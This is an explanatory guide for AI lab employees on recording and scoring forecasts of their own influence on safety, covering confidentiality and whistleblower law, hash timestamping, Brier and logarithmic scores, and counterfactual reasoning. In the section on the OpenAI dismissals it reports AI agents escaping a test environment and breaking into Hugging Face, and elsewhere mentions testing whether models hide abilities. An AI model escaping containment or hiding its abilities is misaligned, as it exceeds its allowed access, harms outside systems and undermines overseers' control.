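| "The leadership will take safety seriously." | From July to September 2027, safety projects will use at least 5% of the computing power that all research teams use, according to the company's own figures. | 20% | 19% |
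| "My work won't speed up dangerous AI." | By 31 December 2027, a team that trains models will have used the evaluation team's test tasks to train a model or to choose between versions of one. The head of training will say whether this has happened. | 45% | 30% |

No single count can fully measure a culture. A rise in incident reports, for example, could mean that staff have become more honest or that the models have become worse. The employee can add a second forecast, such as how many people will say in the annual staff survey that they feel free to report problems.

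The estimates are also useful before anything has happened. The employee who hopes the leadership will take safety seriously thinks their presence changes the chance of this by one percentage point. They may still care about it a great deal, but it is a poor reason for them to stay. In the third row, the event is a harm, and the employee thinks their work makes it 15 percentage points more likely. They might not have noticed this if they had only written about the good they hoped to do.

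### One researcher's ten forecasts

Suppose a researcher joins an AI lab's evaluation team, and the team tests new models for dangerous abilities before the company releases them. On 4 January 2027 the researcher writes down ten changes they intend to help bring about during the year, none of which happened at the company the year before. Beside each change, they record the probability that it will happen if they work for it as planned.

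| No. | Event, by 31 December 2027 | Probability | Evidence that will settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team uses a new standard format for every test report it files from October to December. | 80% | The reports |
| 2 | The company fills at least two new posts on the evaluation team. | 70% | The staff list |
| 3 | The team replaces its outdated test of hacking ability with a harder one. | 90% | The team's list of current tests |
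| 4 | The team has at least 14 days to test the year's last major model before its release. | 60% | Access logs and the release date |
| 5 | The company adopts a new pre-release test, which checks whether a model is hiding abilities. | 70% | The written release policy |
| 6 | An outside organisation tests one of the company's models before its release. | 50% | The organisation's report |
| 7 | The company publishes the team's full results for at least one model, including the tests it failed. | 80% | The published report |
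| 8 | The company postpones a release by at least a week, and the written decision cites the team's results. | 30% | The written decision |
| 9 | The team holds at least nine monthly meetings with the people who train the models. | 90% | The team calendar |
| 10 | The company adopts a rule that the chief executive must give written reasons for overruling the team. | 20% | The written release policy |

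The list mixes small changes to the team's own routine with large ones that need leadership's agreement. If the researcher had written only about report formats and meetings, they could have forecast well without learning anything about their influence over the company.

Behind each row is a fuller entry, with a without-me estimate. The entry for the fifth forecast reads:

- *Resolution criterion:* True if the release policy in force on 31 December 2027 requires the test for every major model. A trial run or an optional test doesn't count. A test with a different name counts if it checks for the same thing.
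- *Probability:* 70%.
- *Without-me estimate:* 50%, assuming that I stay in the job but do no work on this test.
- *Reasons:* In the past two years, staff proposed eight new tests and the company adopted four of them within a year. A colleague has already suggested this one and will probably argue for it whatever I do, so I expect it to do about as well as the others without my help. I plan to build a working version by April and try it on a current model, which nobody else has time to do.
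- *Possible harm:* If the test uncovers hidden abilities, product teams may want to use them. I will ask in July and December whether they have.

The researcher therefore expects to raise the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points. If the company adopts the test, the researcher can see from the entry that in January they thought it had an even chance without their help.

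## What may an employee record, and who may read it?

The entry for the researcher's fifth forecast mentions an unannounced test, the contents of the company's release policy and the number of tests the company adopted in the past two years. The company would probably regard all three as confidential. If the researcher typed the entry on a home laptop, the company might have grounds to dismiss or sue them, and a court could order them to hand over the entry. It is usually safest to keep confidential details on the company's systems, with its permission, and to keep at home only notes that would reveal nothing about the company to a stranger. Laws and contracts vary, so an employee should ask an employment lawyer before starting the record.

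### Contracts, trade secrets and company rules

Staff at AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. These agreements tend to cover almost anything the company has not published, and often require people who leave to return every document, including their own notes. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information" after other processes have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

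Trade secret law applies even without a contract. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. A launch date or a failed test could qualify. Trade secret law can also cover what an employee writes down from memory. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a client list a former employee had memorized had the same protection as one on paper. In the European Union, making an unauthorized copy of a document that contains a trade secret can be unlawful even if nobody else sees the copy.

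The company may also claim the notes themselves. Section 2860 of California's Labor Code gives employers everything that employees acquire through their work, apart from their pay. Employers can usually read whatever is on their own systems, and many forbid staff to forward work documents to a personal email address. Pasting an entry into a personal chatbot account gives a copy to another company, which may be a competitor.

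### Lawsuits

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits allege that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They support their case with executives' public statements and news reports, but the best evidence of what a company knows usually comes from inside it, so a diary entry such as "nobody on my team trusts this test" would interest their lawyers.

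California's Code of Civil Procedure lets each side demand documents that are relevant to the case or likely to lead to usable evidence. The parties can also subpoena people outside the suit, including employees and any friend who holds a copy of the record. A judge may weigh the writer's privacy against the need for evidence and restrict who sees the record, but diaries have no general exemption, and sending an existing diary to a lawyer does not make it privileged. This suit may fail before anyone asks for private notes.

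Lawyers have already used one such journal against an AI company. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, they obtained private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote about its future, and newspapers were quoting them by January 2026. Brockman was a defendant, so an ordinary employee is less likely to face the same demand. But an employee who does face one can't escape it by deleting the file. Section 135 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to destroy something to keep it out of evidence, knowing that it is about to be produced.

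An employee should expect that a hostile lawyer may one day read any entry aloud. That expectation could make the employee less candid, which would damage the record. It helps to write down observations and probabilities and leave out gossip, which the scoring doesn't need.

### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain things to certain recipients.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
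|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act, immunity provision | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
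| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended by Article 87 of the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |

SB 53 goes further than most American law because it covers a danger even if it isn't illegal. However, the danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars' worth of damage, in a single incident. This part of the law doesn't cover an engineer with no responsibility for safety, who has to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower statute, which concerns suspected violations of law. Staff in London come under British law, which covers danger to anyone's health or safety.

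Keeping a private diary is not reporting, so none of these provisions protects it. They don't protect showing it to a friend, either. If an employee later reports a danger, the law may protect the report but still leave them liable for other things they did with the same information. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to claims under trade secret law and does not mention breach of contract. It also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

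A 2016 Massachusetts case shows how narrow the new immunity can be. The insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken documents from the office and given them to a lawyer. Loftus invoked the immunity and asked the court to dismiss the claim. The court refused because it could not yet tell which documents he had taken, or whether he would use them only to investigate a possible violation of law.

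The European directive gives whistleblowers more protection for how they obtained information. They are not liable for obtaining it unless the way they did so was a crime in itself, but this protection applies only if they make a protected report.

A private record can still help an employee who reports a concern. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A dated note of when the employee raised the concern, and with whom, could help show that the report came before the dismissal.

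### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By 1 October, OpenAI had fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety.

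OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed (AFP, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publicly describe any specific violation.

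Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

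Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was Wang's access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and its IT department did not remove it when Wang asked. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes, according to the letter. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni checked with managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

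OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The two accounts may overlap, since someone can break a rule by accident, or break one that colleagues had been ignoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out both accounts.

Neither side mentioned a private diary, so the case doesn't show that keeping one leads to dismissal. But OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information, and a diary full of internal details would give any employer a similar reason, whatever its real motive. The researchers' account also suggests that it is risky to rely on one's own sense of what is sensitive, or on a manager's informal support. An employee who shares anything outside the company should get written approval and record the date, the approver and the rule that applied. That record should be kept somewhere the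 company allows. Korbak described a security guard who took the badge and escorted Korbak out of the building, and someone who leaves that way can't go back for their files.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a report relayed by The Decoder in 2024. The main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a brainstorming memo shared with outside researchers six months earlier, according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, when pressed to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. An employee could easily put a line like that in a forecast without thinking it secret.

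### An entry without confidential content

Removing names is not enough. "The chief executive refused to delay the launch" is confidential even if the entry identifies neither the chief executive nor the product. A home entry should make sense only to someone who can open the company's own files. For the fifth forecast, the researcher could divide the template's contents like this:

| At home | On the company's systems |
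|---|---|
| Request 5 adopted by 31 December 2027 | What request 5 is, and exactly what counts as adoption |
| Probability 70%, without me 50% | The four tests adopted out of eight, and the colleague who suggested this one |
| Hours spent each month | What the researcher did, whom they asked and what they answered |
| Outcome: yes or no | The policy that settles it |

The researcher can still calculate a Brier score from the left-hand column. They should not keep a key to the numbered requests at home, because the key would be as confidential as the original entry. A very strict contract might cover even the left-hand column, so the researcher should ask permission to keep it.

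The researcher could also forecast something the company will publish. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to release a report with each new frontier model, so there will be documents to check. The researcher could write, "By 31 December 2027, the company will have published a report describing a required test for hidden abilities." Anyone can score this forecast, but publication is a different event from adoption and needs its own probabilities. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the company would publish such a report if it adopted the test, and no chance otherwise. The probability then falls from 70% to 56%, the without-me estimate from 50% to 40%, and the expected impact from 20 percentage points to 16.

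This works only if the wording doesn't reveal an unannounced plan. The researcher should also keep the forecast off public forecasting websites, where readers could treat an insider's probability as a hint.

A company-held record is safer for anything that needs test results, internal statistics or colleagues' words. The employee might use a private folder or the notes they share with a manager, and a colleague with the right access can act as outside scorer. But the employer can read the file, may delete it under its normal retention rules, and will keep it when the employee leaves. Thoughts about quitting, savings or conscience are better kept at home, provided they don't repeat internal information.

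### Proving when an entry was written

The employee can use a cryptographic hash to prove later that they wrote a forecast before the outcome, without showing it to anyone at the time. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With the common method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to work backwards from a SHA-256 hash to an unpredictable text, or to find two texts with the same hash.

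The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the finished entry as a plain text file.
2. Use a password manager to generate 32 random letters and digits, and paste them at the end of the file.
3. Calculate the file's SHA-256 hash, which is 64 characters long. Most computers have a built-in command for this.
4. Send the hash alone to a trustworthy person, or to a timestamping service such as OpenTimestamps, which uses the public Bitcoin ledger to fix the date.
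5. Keep the file exactly as it is, with a backup.
6. To prove the date later, show someone the file. They calculate its hash and compare it with the dated one.

The random characters stop people from guessing the entry. Suppose a colleague suspects that it reads "The company will adopt the test by", followed by a date in 2027 and a whole-number percentage. Without the random characters, a laptop could hash all 365 × 101 = 36,865 possible versions in under a second and find the one that matches. The colleague would have to try more than 10<sup>57</sup> endings for each version if the entry included them.

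A matching hash proves that the file existed by the date of the timestamp, but not who wrote it, whether it is true, or that the writer made no other forecasts. An employee could hash one file predicting that the company will adopt a test and another predicting that it won't, then reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, they can put all the year's opening forecasts in one numbered file and send its hash to a person who knows to expect only one hash.

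Hashing does not make it lawful to keep confidential text at home, and a court can still demand the file. Hashing is more useful for a record on the company's systems. With the company's permission, the researcher could leave the full file there, including the random characters, and keep only the hash. If the company later dismissed the researcher and a court ordered it to produce the file, the hash would show whether anyone had changed any of it.

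## How are forecasts of one's own influence scored?

By the end of 2027, all ten of the researcher's forecasts have come due. Three of the forecast events happened: the team uses the standard report format, it has replaced its outdated hacking test, and the company requires the new test for hidden abilities. The other seven did not, although the researcher worked toward all of them as planned. A scoring rule combines the probabilities and outcomes into one number, which the researcher can compare with the score of someone who knew nothing about the company.

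### The Brier score

The most widely used rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by saying something they didn't believe. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given to each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Saying 50% every time earns exactly 0.25 whatever happens, because every gap is 0.5.

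Squaring the gaps removes the reward for exaggeration. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system by claiming unjustified certainty would be "fooling nobody but himself". Suppose an event has a 70% chance. If the score were the plain gap, a forecaster who said 100% would expect to score 0.30, and one who honestly said 70% would expect a worse 0.42. With squared gaps, the honest forecaster expects 0.21 and the exaggerator 0.30. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a wrong probability adds the square of its error to the expected score. An error of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 0.01, but an error of 40 points adds 0.16.

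The researcher's results look like this:

| No. | Event | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard report format | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | Two new posts filled | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 3 | Harder hacking test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 14 days of testing | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 5 | New pre-release test | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | Outside testing | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| 7 | Full results published | 80% | No | 0.64 |
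| 8 | Release postponed | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 9 | Nine monthly meetings | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 10 | Written reasons for overruling the team | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The squared gaps for the ten forecasts add up to 2.82, so the Brier score is 0.282. The researcher would have scored better, at 0.25, by saying 50% every time. More than half of the total came from two forecasts, on the meetings and the publication of full results, both of which had seemed close to routine.

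The score is also worse than 0.178, which is what the researcher could have expected if all ten probabilities had been right. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known in January that exactly three events would happen. Brier's paper contains a similar example, with ten real forecasts of rain and three wet occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs to 2 instead of 1, so about 0.095 on the modern one. Three of the ten forecast events happened in both cases, but the weather forecaster had a much better idea of which ones would.

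However, the comparison with 0.25 depends on just one or two meetings. If the team had reached nine, the researcher's score would have been 0.202, which is better than always saying 50%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasting researchers usually call this ability resolution, but discrimination is a less confusing name because the ability is unrelated to resolution criteria.

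A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which proposals are more likely to be adopted. The company in the example adopted four of the eight new tests that staff proposed in the past two years. Someone who gave each proposal a 50% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not have helped a colleague decide which test was worth building.

The researcher seems to have had the opposite problem. On average, they gave 80% to the three events that happened and 57% to the seven that didn't, so they had some idea of which changes were easier. But nearly all the probabilities were too high. Halving them all would have kept their order and reduced the score from 0.282 to 0.176, which suggests that the problem was the size of the probabilities rather than their order. The researcher could only have known to halve them in hindsight.

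A low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration, as Hoessly points out. If the researcher had given 80% to ten events that were practically certain, and all ten had happened, they would have scored an excellent 0.04 despite being underconfident. The score also depends on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who knows the true chances exactly will average about 0.25 on events with a 50% chance, but about 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. No single pass mark therefore suits every set of questions, and an employee whose score falls from one year to the next may have become a better forecaster or just picked more predictable events.

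*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of people on a forecasting website, faced this difficulty because users could choose their own questions, so it compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. An employee who forecasts alone can't make this comparison unless a colleague with the right access also writes down a probability for each event. Otherwise, the employee can compare their score with what they would have earned by using past frequencies, such as the four tests adopted out of eight.

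### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines it as the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a researcher gives an event 90% and it happens, the score is ln 0.9, or about −0.11. If it doesn't happen, the score is ln 0.1, or about −2.30. The best score is 0, and lower scores are worse. This rule also rewards honest probabilities.

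On the ten forecasts, the researcher's average logarithmic score is −0.80, compared with −0.69 for always saying 50%, so the researcher does worse than that baseline under both rules. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If the researcher had given the meetings 99% instead of 90%, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.282 to 0.299, but the average logarithmic score would have fallen from −0.80 to −1.03. At 100%, the Brier score would have been 0.301 and the average logarithmic score would have been minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts could raise.

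*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses calculus to explain the difference. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for a small error is the same whatever the true probability *q*. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 when *q* is 50% and about 101 when *q* is 99%, so the same error is penalized about 25 times as heavily at 99% as at 50%.

The logarithmic score's severity is useful if it matters whether a danger has a 1% or a 0.01% chance, but less useful for someone learning to forecast. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) counts the infinite penalty as a practical drawback and warns that people may overreact after losing enormous numbers of points on a few confident mistakes. Most forecasts about company policy lie between 10% and 90%, where the Brier score is adequate and easier to calculate by hand.

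### How much ten forecasts can show

With so few forecasts, it helps to count the successes before looking at the score. The researcher's probabilities add up to 6.4, so they implicitly predicted 6.4 successes. If the events are independent, the variance of the number of successes is the sum of *f*(1 − *f*) over the ten forecasts, which is 1.78, so the standard deviation is about 1.33. The actual count of three is about 2.5 standard deviations below that prediction. If the probabilities had been right, there would have been only about a 1.6% chance of three or fewer successes.

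The Brier score gives a weaker signal, at about 1.6 standard deviations worse than the researcher's probabilities implied. The count is more sensitive here because the researcher erred consistently in one direction, whereas the Brier score treats errors in both directions alike. But the count can miss serious errors that cancel out, such as giving 90% to an event that fails and 10% to one that happens. Hoessly describes a version of the count called calibration in the large, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. For the researcher, this is 64% minus 30%, or 34 percentage points.

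Ten forecasts are enough to detect an error of that size, but not a moderate one. If five of the events had happened, the researcher would still have been 14 points too optimistic on this measure, but a forecaster with perfectly accurate probabilities would see five or fewer successes about 24% of the time, so the result could plausibly have been chance.

Ten forecasts are also too few for a calibration curve, which charts how often events happened at each level of confidence. The researcher gave 90% to two events, 80% to two and 70% to two. In each pair, one event happened. The researcher's 90% forecasts may be no more likely to come true than their 70% forecasts, or the identical results may be chance. By the method Open Philanthropy uses for its own charts, one success in two is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 86%. The other four forecasts each had a confidence level that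 no other forecast shared, so the chart could show only 0% or 100% at those levels. Even a hundred independent forecasts, all at 80%, would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

These calculations also overstate the strength of the evidence, because events at one company are not independent. If a rival launched a powerful model in March, the leadership might shorten testing, freeze hiring and cancel meetings, and several of the researcher's forecasts would fail for the same reason. Suppose there had been a one-in-five chance of such a hurried year, in which about three successes would be expected instead of the 7.25 expected in a normal year. The overall expectation would still be 6.4, but the chance of three or fewer successes would rise from 1.6% to roughly 13%. The ten linked forecasts would then test the researcher's optimism only about as well as four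 independent ones.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores AI systems on forecasting questions, similarly warns that its statistical tests treat the questions as independent, which may overstate confidence in the results if events are correlated. It suggests that drawing questions from many subjects and sources reduces this concern somewhat. An employee whose forecasts all concern one employer lacks that variety, but can note beside each failure whether it had the same cause as another.

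The researcher was therefore probably much too optimistic about 2027 and should lower their probabilities for 2028, but they don't have enough evidence to calculate a precise correction. They should also note which events happened late. If the company fills the two posts in February 2028, the forecast is still false, but the researcher may have misjudged the company's speed rather than its willingness.

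### Results from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell

Few organisations have published scores for forecasts about their own work. The two best examples come from charitable funding, where staff predict what will happen after they recommend a grant. Like employees at an AI lab, they forecast events they hope to influence.

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had marked 743 of their 2,850 predictions as true or false. Prieto reported an average Brier score of 0.217. About half the events had happened, so 0.25 was a sensible benchmark, and staff had beaten it by a modest amount. Open Philanthropy also published the results at each level of confidence:

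| Probability given | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The shares mostly rise with the probabilities, as they should, except in the last row, where events that staff had considered nearly certain happened only slightly more than half the time. That row contains just eight forecasts, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If each event had a 90% probability, three or more of the eight would have failed to happen only about 4% of the time.

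In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a set of slides for a workshop, the score is split into its parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.004 is the tiny penalty for poor calibration. The 0.037 is the credit for discrimination, out of a possible 0.250. The 0.250 measures how uncertain the events were to begin with, and is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of events that happened. So staff judged their own uncertainty well, but knew little about which grants would meet their targets. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that calibration comes from reflection and training, while discrimination requires research into each question. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. The slides show no apparent improvement over time.

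Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the report's claim of good calibration. One observed that the errors at both ends of the scale pointed towards overconfidence, even if most were individually small enough to be chance. Prieto agreed in a reply on Open Philanthropy's post and fitted a line to the ten points on the calibration chart. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, but the 95% confidence interval for Open Philanthropy's slope ran from 0.772 to 0.996, which suggests some overconfidence.

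An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% and 100%, so unlikely events happen more often than they expect and likely events less often. An optimist, by contrast, gives probabilities that are too high for good events and too low for bad ones. Open Philanthropy could not test for optimism properly because only 2% of its predictions were about bad outcomes. The researcher can't test for it properly either, because all ten of their forecasts are about changes they wanted. Someone who overestimated the probability of every event, good or bad, would have produced the same results. A few forecasts of unwelcome events, such as a cut in the team's budget, would help to distinguish optimism from this general overestimation.

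GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective charities, has had similar results. It was already experimenting with numerical forecasts in 2017 but had not decided how often to revisit them (GiveWell, 2017), and it did not gather them into a database until 2023. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* reports that 198 of the 660 forecasts GiveWell made between 2021 and 2023 had known outcomes. Events that staff had given less than a 50% chance happened slightly more often than predicted, and events given more than 50% happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and a quarter of those events happened.

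GiveWell considered its score reasonable, but learned more from the forecasts it could not resolve. Staff had often predicted the result of an analysis that they didn't finish by the due date. In January 2022, they gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate a water chlorination programme to be at least "6x to 8x" as cost-effective as giving people cash, but by April they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. It's also unclear how they would have scored a result of seven. GiveWell concluded that both it and the organisations it funds are often too optimistic about timelines. An employee who expects a company to change a policy within six months may well make the same mistake.

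Open Philanthropy's results are less reliable because staff usually scored their own forecasts and left many overdue ones unscored. Prieto warned that staff may also have chosen events that were easier to predict. Outsiders could help, but they would lack background knowledge and would need access to confidential information. An AI lab employee seeking outside help would face the same two obstacles. Prieto added that all the analysis was exploratory because the hypotheses were formed after the data had been examined.

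Neither organisation appears to have published a later round of scores. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. GiveWell planned to repeat its analysis every year, but has since published detailed reviews of individual grants, which compare the original estimates of impact with newer ones. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, published in 2025, reports that one grant prevented an estimated 7,900 deaths instead of the expected 4,300, and another about 450 instead of 2,200. These reviews produce no Brier score, because they compare one estimate with another, but they do estimate the size of an effect, which a true-or-false forecast leaves out.

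### Accurate forecasts and actual influence

In 2017, health facilities in Tanzania had the antibiotic amoxicillin in stock about half the time. GiveWell funded Results for Development to help the government improve the supply, and by 2022 availability had risen to about 90%. The grant met its main objective, so anyone who had forecast this would have scored well. But as GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) explains, the government had wanted to increase the supply anyway, and it is very hard to know whether the grant was responsible. Supplies of several medicines that the grant did not target also rose over the same period, though more slowly.

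Scoring cannot remove this uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gives it as one reason for making forecasts, because staff may never learn whether a grant caused a success, but they can check whether the events they predicted took place. That makes them accountable for their expectations, which is valuable, but a Brier score measures only how accurate their forecasts were and not whether they influenced the events.

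The researcher's fifth forecast has the same limit. The company adopted the new test, so the 70% forecast has a squared gap of 0.09. The without-me estimate of 50% can't be scored, because it assumes the researcher did nothing about the test, when in fact they built a prototype. The prototype may have persuaded the leadership, or the colleague who first suggested the test might have succeeded without it. The score would be 0.09 in either case, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as who made the decision and why, to judge whether they caused the change.

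## How can one judge what would have happened without oneself?

The researcher can't measure exactly what difference their prototype of the test for hidden abilities made, because they would have to compare 2027 at their company with the same year there without the prototype. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In Holland's notation, *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) is the outcome if *u*, such as a person or company, receives a treatment, and *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) is the outcome if it doesn't. The effect of the treatment is *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*), but only one of the two outcomes occurs, just as a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one.

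One can assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on assumes it would otherwise have stayed off, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. Employees reason the same way when they point out that the company ignored an idea for two years and accepted it a month after they took it up. This reasoning works only if nothing else relevant changed that month, and at an AI lab, a rival may well have launched a product or a new law may have passed. The alternative is to apply a treatment to some members of a group and not others, then compare the average outcomes. This gives the average effect across the group but not the effect on any one member. Holland noted that both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

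The size of an effect also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The prototype may have made a large difference compared with doing nothing, but none compared with sending the head of testing a two-line message. The researcher's entry for the fifth forecast defined "without me" as staying in the job and doing no work on this test, so the relevant comparison is with doing nothing.

### From two estimates to one probability

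In January the researcher gave the test a 70% chance of adoption with their effort and a 50% chance without it. Imagine 100 versions of 2027 that all look the same to the researcher in January. The company adopts the test in 70 of them if the researcher works on it, and in 50 if they don't. If the effort can never backfire, those 50 are all among the 70, and the effort makes the difference in the other 20. Once the researcher knows that the company has adopted the test, the chance that their effort made the difference is

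(0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 29%.

By the researcher's own figures, the company would probably have adopted the test anyway. The expected impact of 20 percentage points covered every outcome, including failure, whereas the 29% applies only after a success. If an event didn't happen, the effort to bring it about made no difference to that result, provided the effort could not backfire.

Efforts at persuasion can backfire, though. A faulty prototype might give the test's opponents an argument, or a manager who would have supported a colleague's suggestion might resent being pressed. The researcher's two estimates are compatible with very different mixtures of the 100 years:

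| What the company would do | If the effort never backfires | If it backfires as often as the estimates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the test either way | 50 | 20 |
| Adopt it only with the effort | 20 | 50 |
| Adopt it only without the effort | 0 | 30 |
| Reject it either way | 30 | 0 |

In the last column, the chance that the effort made the difference is 50/70, or 71%. That column is far-fetched, because it assumes the effort would ruin the test's chances in 30 years out of 100. If that happened in only five years, the figure would be 25/70, or 36%. Oddly, if the two estimates stay the same, a success is more likely to have depended on the effort the more often the effort could have done harm.

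The result is also sensitive to the without-me estimate. If the researcher had written 35% instead of 50%, the chance that they made the difference would be 50%, and if they had written 65%, it would be 7%.

### Traces of a decision

Political scientists often have to explain events that happened only once. Many use process tracing, which means judging whether one thing caused another by looking for the traces that each rival explanation should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) gives the example of research into why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises after the Second World War. One explanation is that horror at the first bombs created a taboo. Before testing whether the taboo affected later decisions, a researcher has to establish that people were horrified, and how widely. Similarly, an employee should first establish who saw the prototype and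 when, which is easier with a log of attempts.

Collier sorts evidence into four tests. The examples in the table apply them to the claim that the prototype made the difference.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker | A manager thanks the researcher for their work on the test |
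| Hoop | The claim survives, unconfirmed | The claim fails | The committee that sets release policy knew of the prototype, or of its results, before deciding |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | The claim is somewhat weaker | The committee's minutes adopt the researcher's wording |
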